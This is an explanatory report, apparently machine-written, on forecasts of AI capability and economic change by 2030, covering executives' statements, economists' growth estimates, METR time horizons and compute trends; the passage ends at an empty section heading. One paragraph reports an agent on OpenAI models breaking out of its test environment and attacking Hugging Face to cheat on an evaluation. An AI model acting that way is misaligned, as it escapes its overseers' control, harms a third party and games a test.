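# Expectations of AI-driven economic and social change by 2030, and how confident forecasters are in them

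## What is predicted for 2030, by whom, and in what terms

Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, the heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made many predictions about the years up to 2030. Several expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, to arrive by about 2030 and transform the economy and society.

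Most economists' predictions for roughly the same period are far smaller. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, most of them for the decade to about 2035. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year, and ten of the 14 are 1.5 points or less. Part of that gap is real disagreement, but a fair part arises because the forecasters are often talking about different things.

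### Capability, economy, society

Predictions about AI can concern capability (what the systems will be able to do), the economy (output, wages and employment) or society (including politics, science, war, family life and how people spend their time). Sufficiently capable AI would not necessarily bring economic and social change with it, though speakers move between these kinds of prediction within a paragraph as if it would. An accounting firm may own software that could do most of its bookkeeping and still employ bookkeepers for years, because clients want a person to answer for the books or because the firm has not yet reorganized its office.

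In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they reject the economic claim that usually accompanies this view. They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because of how economies absorb a technology.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted both continuity and upheaval in society. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also expected the decade to be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in other very important ways. Both predictions may well turn out true, but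 it is hard to think of a 2035 that would prove both wrong. Most predictions about society are similarly hard to test. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis described the time after AGI as "uncharted territory", a description that cannot be scored as a forecast.

Forecasters also make each claim with some degree of confidence. "Possible" commits them to very little, since an event with a one-in-ten chance is possible. "Likely" means more probable than not. "Nearly certain" has to mean about 95%, so that a person who says it of twenty separate events expects to be wrong about one. The degree of confidence should differ from claim to claim within a single forecast. For example, an economic upheaval that depends on AGI can't be more probable than AGI, and is usually much less probable.

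### What the company leaders have said

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the plainest statement of near-certainty. In February 2025, after an international AI summit in Paris, Anthropic published his view that AI's capabilities would soon resemble a new state full of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". In the same sentence he mentioned profound economic and societal implications, but he did not say how large they would be or when they would come. He was less certain about the economy, writing that the country of geniuses "could represent the largest change to the global labor market in human history" and that AI "has the potential" to speed up growth. His "almost certainly" applies to AI's capabilities, so citing the statement as a near-certain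 forecast of economic upheaval by 2030 would misrepresent it.

Eleven months later, Amodei was less definite about the date. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", which would mean 2027 or 2028, but that it might be "considerably further out". That could easily mean after 2030, which his earlier wording all but excluded. He did not hedge in the same way about the stakes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, quotes him as writing that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

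Amodei has made two numerical predictions about what AI could do to the economy. He said in the *New York Times* in February 2026, according to Moll and Imas, that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. He has also forecast that entry-level office workers may lose their jobs to automation within five years, according to *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

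Hassabis claims less certainty than Amodei but predicts at least as large a change. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said he expected AGI in 2030 "plus or minus a year" (the automated transcript prints the year as "20, 30"). He described its effect as "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution was, 10 times faster", meaning over a decade rather than a century, and added that this was probably an underestimate. He also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" and said there was "just huge uncertainty".

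Demis Hassabis has predicted AGI in 2030, "plus or minus a year", and the newsletter The AI Corner reports him giving AGI by 2030 roughly a 50% chance. The two statements are consistent, because a best guess of 2030 leaves about half the probability on later years, but the first sounds more certain and would lead a listener to plan differently. His date has since moved closer. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) relates from a *Wall Street Journal* profile that by October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, so in 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. Kanchwala notes that other outlets recorded still longer windows from early 2026, so it is unclear how far Hassabis has shifted.

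Altman's predictions have the loosest thresholds of the three. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune, 2025). Taken literally, that had already happened in one field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, had produced some 200 million structures, when a single one used to take researchers years. Altman also said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30 to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", but gave no date or probability. In February 2026 he said that by the end of 2028, "if we are right", more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centers than outside them (Fortune, 2026), though intellectual capacity has no agreed unit of measurement.

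### How the date moves with the definition

By July 2026 Altman was saying that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, had already arrived. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast, as reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Others place it later. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that people would look back in ten years and see that they had been standing in its "foothills". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the term in 2005, expected human-level AI around 2029 but the merging of people and computers only around 2045.

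The week before Altman's remark, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this fell short of a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson reserves the term for an AI with its own goals and the means to sustain itself, so he and Altman disagreed about the definition of singularity rather than about what had happened.

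The term "AGI" has the same problem in a milder form. Hassabis, as Kanchwala reports, uses it to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In an earlier interview with Kantrowitz, he asked whether a system could invent Go, rather than just play it well. Nearly every living person would fail these tests. An AI of 2029 might do almost all office work as well as the people who do it now and still be unable to originate a theory of gravity. It would meet the definition of AGI at the head of this section but fail the Einstein test.

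Amodei mostly avoids the term "AGI" and speaks of "powerful AI". At Davos in January 2025, Kanchwala notes, he thought AI would take two or three years to become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". In *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks readers to suppose that 50 million minds, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in about 2027. In raw ability that is a higher bar than matching people, and Amodei gives it an earlier date than Hassabis gives AGI, so they disagree by more than the couple of years between their forecasts. The forecasts also depend on which tasks count. Nursing, plumbing and warehouse work involve many tasks that are not purely cognitive, and a definition that includes them requires good robots as well as good software.

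### What a growth rate means

Most economic predictions are growth rates. Real gross domestic product (GDP) growth is the yearly percentage change in the total value of the goods and services a country produces, after removing inflation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of forecasters and experts, reports that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect US real GDP to grow about 2.0% a year over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

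After n years of growth at a yearly rate g, an economy is (1 + g)ⁿ times its starting size. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich seems like a lot, and it requires (1 + g)¹⁵ = 2, which gives g = 4.7%.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Where the rate appears |
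|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | Usual medium-run US baseline |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | Twice as rich in 15 years |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | Low end of Amodei's range |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 times | High end of Amodei's range |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 times | One reading of Sholto Douglas |

The last two rows need some explanation. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas, who quote both, take Douglas to mean a doubling every year. He may have meant that, but the words they quote give no interval. Even one doubling over the whole decade would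 need growth of 7.2% a year, and two would need about 15%, which is Amodei's upper figure. Doubling every year would make the economy about a thousand times larger by the end of the decade.

The size of the economy in 2030 also depends on when growth speeds up. If US growth jumped to 15% at the start of 2027 and stayed there, the economy would be 75% larger by the end of 2030. At 4.7% it would be 20% larger, and at 2% it would be 8% larger. No one expects an overnight jump, though, and an economy that grows at 2% for the first several years has to grow well above 4.7% a year in the rest to double in 15 years.

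### What economists and official bodies expect

The 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is among the lowest in Cunningham's collection. Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than 0.71% in total over ten years. He assumed that 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within the decade. He put the average saving in labor costs on the automated tasks at 27%.

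Several other forecasts draw on Acemoglu's. Researchers at the European Central Bank (0.29 points a year for the euro area) and the International Monetary Fund (0.2 points for Europe) adapted his method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model (0.15 points for the US) uses the same 23% figure. Some higher forecasts also rely on earlier work. The Bank for International Settlements forecasts 2.5 points, but its economists assumed the underlying productivity boost of 1.5 points a year, based on work by Goldman Sachs and by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. Counting each forecast separately would overstate how much independent analysis supports them.

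The entries also don't all measure the same thing. In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in US total factor productivity, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual growth in output per worker. Goldman Sachs' forecast of 1.5 points covers the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, which may not include 2030.

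The two very high entries rest on assumptions about automation that the modelers don't necessarily hold. Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year in a scenario where AI can do every human task within 20 years. The research group Epoch AI built a model that produces 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings. Cunningham lists both as extra growth. They are total growth rates, but the difference hardly matters at figures this large. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch AI work, said he did not personally predict 30% average growth in the US over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes forecasts running from 0.1% to 30% a year, but the top figure is a model result that its lead author doesn't expect.

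Without those two, the highest figure in the collection is 2.8 percentage points, from a favorable scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Added to baseline growth of about 2%, that gives a little under 5% a year, close to the 4 to 5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline and "already massive". Survey forecasts are lower still, with a median of 2.5% growth even among employees of AI companies.

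Acemoglu and Amodei answered different questions, so quoting one against the other would be a mistake. Acemoglu's figure depends on an assumption about capability and adoption (4.6% of tasks) that would be badly wrong if Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" existed. Korinek, for example, has worked on scenarios with different assumptions. He co-authored both the 2.8-point scenario and the 18% one, and he now works at Anthropic, where he helped produce three more.

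*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the US from 2026 to 2030. In the modest scenario, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarizes it, people use AI for 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, they use AI for 12% of tasks, GDP is 8.3% larger and unemployment is 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, GDP is 32% larger, unemployment reaches nearly 12%, and labor's share of national income falls from about 60% now to 45%.

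The middle case shows again how far capability and output can part company. By 2030 AI is capable of half of all knowledge work, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, yet people still do most such work without it. Double-digit growth appears only in the extreme case, which would probably need AI that improves itself, plus very fast adoption. Even there it comes late. A gain of 32% over four years averages about 7% a year of extra growth, so the 15% a year that Anthropic mentions must describe the end of the period. (Anthropic adds that such an economy doubles every 4.5 years. With yearly compounding it is five.)

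Korinek and colleagues put no probabilities on the three scenarios. Some of the outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated the change already visible in the data. Oddly, the growth rate Amodei has publicly mentioned is at the extreme end of his own company's model.

### Four things to ask of a prediction

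Judging a claim about 2030 requires knowing which threshold the speaker has in mind. "Transform the economy" might mean 4.7% growth or 30%, and "AGI" might mean AI as capable as a competent office worker or as Einstein.

"By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. A growth forecast for 2030 can refer to the rate during that year or to how much the economy has grown by then, and a country can be growing at 10% in 2030 while still being only modestly richer than in 2026. An AI capability that arrives in December 2030 would fulfill a forecast about AI but come too late to affect that year's GDP.

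A forecast should give its probability as a number. "Could" is compatible with both 5% and 95%, and Hassabis' "plus or minus a year" turned out to accompany a forecast with even odds. If the forecaster gives no number, whoever judges the forecast has to supply a range, and it is safer to supply separate ranges for capability, the economy and society than to use one confident adverb for all three.

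Finally, it matters which measure a forecast uses, because US GDP and world GDP can diverge, as can total output and output per person. Anthropic's percentages are relative to a hypothetical 2030 without AI, which no statistical agency will observe. Moll and Imas concede that GDP may also miss part of AI's effect on people's welfare, so a disappointing growth figure wouldn't by itself show that little had changed.

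Moll and Imas have bet that real GDP per person in the US will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet uses a published statistic and has a fixed threshold and end date. But the threshold is so high that growth of 8% in 2032, around four times the usual rate, would not lose them the bet.

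## Reading and extending the measures of AI capability

Most arguments that AGI will arrive by about 2030 extend a trend in what AI models can already do, usually the trend in their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

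### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, so one slow worker affects the result less than in an ordinary average (the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours rather than five). AI agents then attempt each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to many hours of engineering.

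METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, α is larger for more capable models, and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is log 4, or 1.39, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). A model whose success falls off slowly can therefore have a long horizon at 50% and a short one at 80%.

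A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, across tasks that take people two hours. People often misread it as meaning that the model works for two hours, or that it has even odds on every such task. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do, and their success rates vary by task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

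### The November 2026 results

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models can now complete work that takes people up to 27 hours with 50% success. They estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal's headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), rounds the result up, since 27 hours is about three and a half working days.

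A rough check supports the pace. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than one every 3.6 months, but the check mixes two sets of tasks.

At 80% success the horizon is much shorter, about three hours in September 2026 according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The two figures come from different months and different tasks, so they may not belong on one curve. If they did, β would be about 0.44, and the horizon at 99% success would be about one minute. METR publishes no 99% figure, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could swing the result. The one-minute figure is only an illustration, but work such as bookkeeping needs a success rate well above 80%.

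The long horizons also rest on thinner data than the short ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Faisal notes that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the data were already thin in 2025, when the suite had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range through which the best models were advancing.

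A test suite also can't show how good a model is once the model solves nearly every task in it. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, but the suite was already close to that point by METR's *February 2026 progress report*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the current rate.

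METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reran the analysis without treating the human times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Forecasts for 2030 depend more on the doubling time, since an error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point equals 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

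### Extending the trend to a year's work

A full-time work year is about 2,000 hours, so a horizon of h hours must double log₂(2,000/h) times to reach it. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives how long that would take.

Going from 27 hours to 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. That is about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 43 months at seven months per doubling, the pace 80,000 Hours gives for the period before 2024. Starting from three hours at 80% success, it takes 9.4 doublings, or about 34 and 66 months at the same two rates. The table adds a lower target of 167 hours, which is one work month.

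| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours at 50% (November 2026) | 3.6 months | September 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 27 hours at 50% (November 2026) | 7 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3 hours at 80% (September 2026) | 3.6 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 3 hours at 80% (September 2026) | 7 months | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |

Even if every measurement is accepted, the date for year-long tasks ranges from autumn 2028 to early 2032. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by about nine months at the fast pace and 20 at the slow one. Switching from the fast pace to the slow one delays it more, by 21 months at 50% success and 32 at 80%. The mid-2030 date, for 50% success at the slow pace, counts as "by 2030" only if the deadline is the end of the year.

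The choice of target matters as much. 80,000 Hours suggests that a model able to do month-long tasks on METR's suite may be close to the productivity of a human machine-learning engineer. Three of the four dates for reaching that point fall before 2030, and the fourth falls very early in 2030. But matching the productivity of one occupation is far from being able to do almost all cognitive tasks, and no time horizon on a software suite would amount to AGI as the term is used here.

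There are arguments for both doubling times, and for shorter or longer ones. 80,000 Hours attributes the speed-up since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt problems and adjust it towards whatever produced correct answers. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training computation in 2024 and now uses most of it, so it can no longer grow faster than the total, which is a reason to expect slower progress. But later doublings could come faster if a model that can finish month-long projects already has most of the skills needed for year-long ones, or if AI speeds up AI research. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, but that doesn't show whether the trend will still hold in 2028.

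Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. When Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI changes with human time, they found that it barely changed between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume in advance that tasks longer than the present limit of about 30 hours will follow the same pattern as shorter ones. Nearly all of the extrapolation from 27 hours to 2,000 hours lies beyond that limit.

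The trend will also be hard to check when the time comes. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same with year-long tasks would occupy a hundred people for a year. METR or its successors will have to estimate how long such tasks take people, and any error in those estimates would directly affect the trend.

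### Freelance work, puzzles, mathematics and loss

Because so much depends on one suite of software tasks, measures that work differently are useful. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

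In odds, that is a 27-fold rise within 13 months, from 1:39 to about 7:10. Another 27-fold rise would bring the score to 95% by the end of 2027. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining projects are presumably harder. The best model still falls short of the professional on most projects. Even so, a rise this large is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is improving only at code and mathematics.

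ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*). Eight months later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize results in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference came from the software around the model, so a low score on such a test may be partly due to a poor setup. In well under a year, models also went from scoring almost nothing to reaching the maximum on one setup.

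The most impressive results are in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

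Models with a 27-hour horizon have proved what mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. This is possible partly because the horizon is the length at which a model has even odds of success on METR's software tasks, and it doesn't limit a model's best work elsewhere. Low success rates also matter less in mathematics. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of its problems, which is a very good result when a computer or a referee can pick out the good proofs and discard the rest. A bookkeeper who got 9% of the accounts right would be useless, especially if finding the correct ones meant redoing all of them. The mathematics is overwhelming evidence that AI can produce something new, but weaker evidence about jobs in which nobody can easily check the work.

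Pretraining loss avoids, at least for now, the problem of models reaching the top scores on tests, after which the tests can't measure further improvement. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so lower is better and no grader has to decide what counts as success. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published the record of its base models' loss on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computation and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

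This makes it less likely that recent gains come only from training models to pass tests. But the record covers one company and one kind of text, and the period of fast improvement is less than a year long. Nobody has a formula for converting a fall in loss into the share of office work that models can do.

### From benchmarks to jobs

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The people it times start each task with little or no background, as a new hire or outside contractor would. Someone who has worked on a program for years may do in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. A 27-hour horizon therefore corresponds to rather less than 27 hours of work by an experienced employee.

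METR also needs tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score, but most jobs also include a lot of work that lacks these features. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass all its tests and still be code that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain, and agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

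Outside software, the time a task takes a human may not be a good measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicts AI success well on METR's suite. But they cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that it predicts success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and an earlier METR study that found a low correlation for understanding videos. If a ten-minute task in some occupation can be harder for AI than a ten-hour one, a single time horizon for that occupation has little meaning, and extending it to 2030 is even less meaningful.

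Some of METR's November tasks called for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

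Evidence from workplaces supports this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that agents at the company completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% time horizon of very roughly three hours, about a ninth of the 27 hours METR estimates.

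The estimates fall much further at an 80% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models can do in real internal use. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Naam says estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher.

Those ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam reconstructs his comparison figures from scores on Epoch's capability index rather than using METR's own measurements. One reconstruction gives 26.7 hours for September 2026, around nine times the three hours that 80,000 Hours reports at 80% success. Compared with three hours, OpenAI's horizon is about 11 times shorter and Google's 20 times shorter. Naam also addresses the objection that some of the tasks employees hand over are impossible. If a tenth were impossible,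 a model would need to succeed on 89% of the others to score 80% overall.

Even so, an 11-fold gap is large enough to change the forecast. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a year's work takes 12.9 doublings. That would take until about August 2030 at 3.6 months per doubling, and until the spring of 2034 at seven months.

Doing many of a job's tasks is also different from doing the whole job. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a software engineer who spends half the day writing code and the rest deciding what to build and coordinating with others. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster, because the other work still takes the engineer as long as before.

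### Whether messy work is catching up

The usual reply is that AI is improving at messy work about as fast as at tidy work, but from a lower starting point. METR reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels, though it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. 80,000 Hours adds that the messier tasks within METR's suite show a similar rate of progress. The autumn's results also show signs of this. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design task, while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46%.

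80,000 Hours also points out that AI agents can become useful abruptly. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step job only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it will finish 82% of the time. Someone who tries the agent a few months before it improves this much would reasonably conclude that it doesn't work, but that conclusion would soon be out of date.

If the reply is right, messiness only delays the forecast dates. A horizon that is ten times shorter but doubles at the same rate is 3.3 doublings behind, which is 12 months at the fast pace and 23 at the slow one. A horizon a hundred times shorter is two to four years behind. That delay would move the forecast for much ordinary office work to shortly after 2030.

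If the time horizon on messy work doubles more slowly, however, the gap keeps widening. For example, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months on tidy tasks and every seven months on messy ones, a tenfold gap today would grow to about a hundredfold in two years.

There is some reason to suspect such a difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The doubling time shortened in fields where a computer can mark the answer, which is also where developers can most easily apply reinforcement learning. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. But that finding covers four months at one company, and the mix of tasks employees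 gave the models may have changed as the models improved.

The doubling time seems likely to be longer for messy work than for other work, though the Remote Labor Index makes an enormous difference hard to believe. A direct measurement would be better evidence than any of these arguments. METR has begun to collect the right sort of tasks, but it still has few that test judgment, and its researcher Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

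## Checking whether money, chips, power and policy allow the trends to continue

AI models' time horizons can keep doubling every few months only if AI companies greatly increase the inputs to their models each year. The main input is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, and the others are better algorithms and more researchers. All of these have grown very fast since 2020, but several can't keep growing that fast into the 2030s.

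### What drives progress, and how fast it is growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute has grown faster than cost because a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. Both estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times for the annual growth in compute, and the largest training run it knows of was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Larger runs have almost certainly followed, but the leading companies disclose little about them.

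Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. He multiplies this by the growth in training compute, which is fourfold a year, to get a 12-fold yearly rise in "effective" compute.

Reinforcement learning and longer thinking use compute and don't add to its supply. Thinking time, meaning how much a model writes to itself before answering, varies enormously. OpenAI's models wrote over 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to reach one mathematical solution. Room for long thinking is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year when the underlying compute rose 2.6-fold.

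Research staff numbers grow more slowly. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and the LessWrong essay *Trends in economic inputs to AI* found that staff numbers at least doubled every year at some companies. Many of these employees sell or maintain products, so headcount is only a rough guide to research effort.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute for a leading training run | 5 times |
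| Cost of a leading training run | 3.5 times |
| Length of a leading training run | 1.4 times |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| OpenAI's staff, 2021 to 2025 | about 1.8 times |

Training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips, which can't go on forever. It has been possible so far partly because the leading developers have taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five developers with the most chips at under half. If two companies with a combined 20% share grow a third faster than the world total, they will hold about 80% within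 five years.

Developers have also trained models for longer. But a run that lasts more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake it. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers can also move their own compute from other uses to training, but only until training uses all of it.

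### Investment, chips, electricity and data

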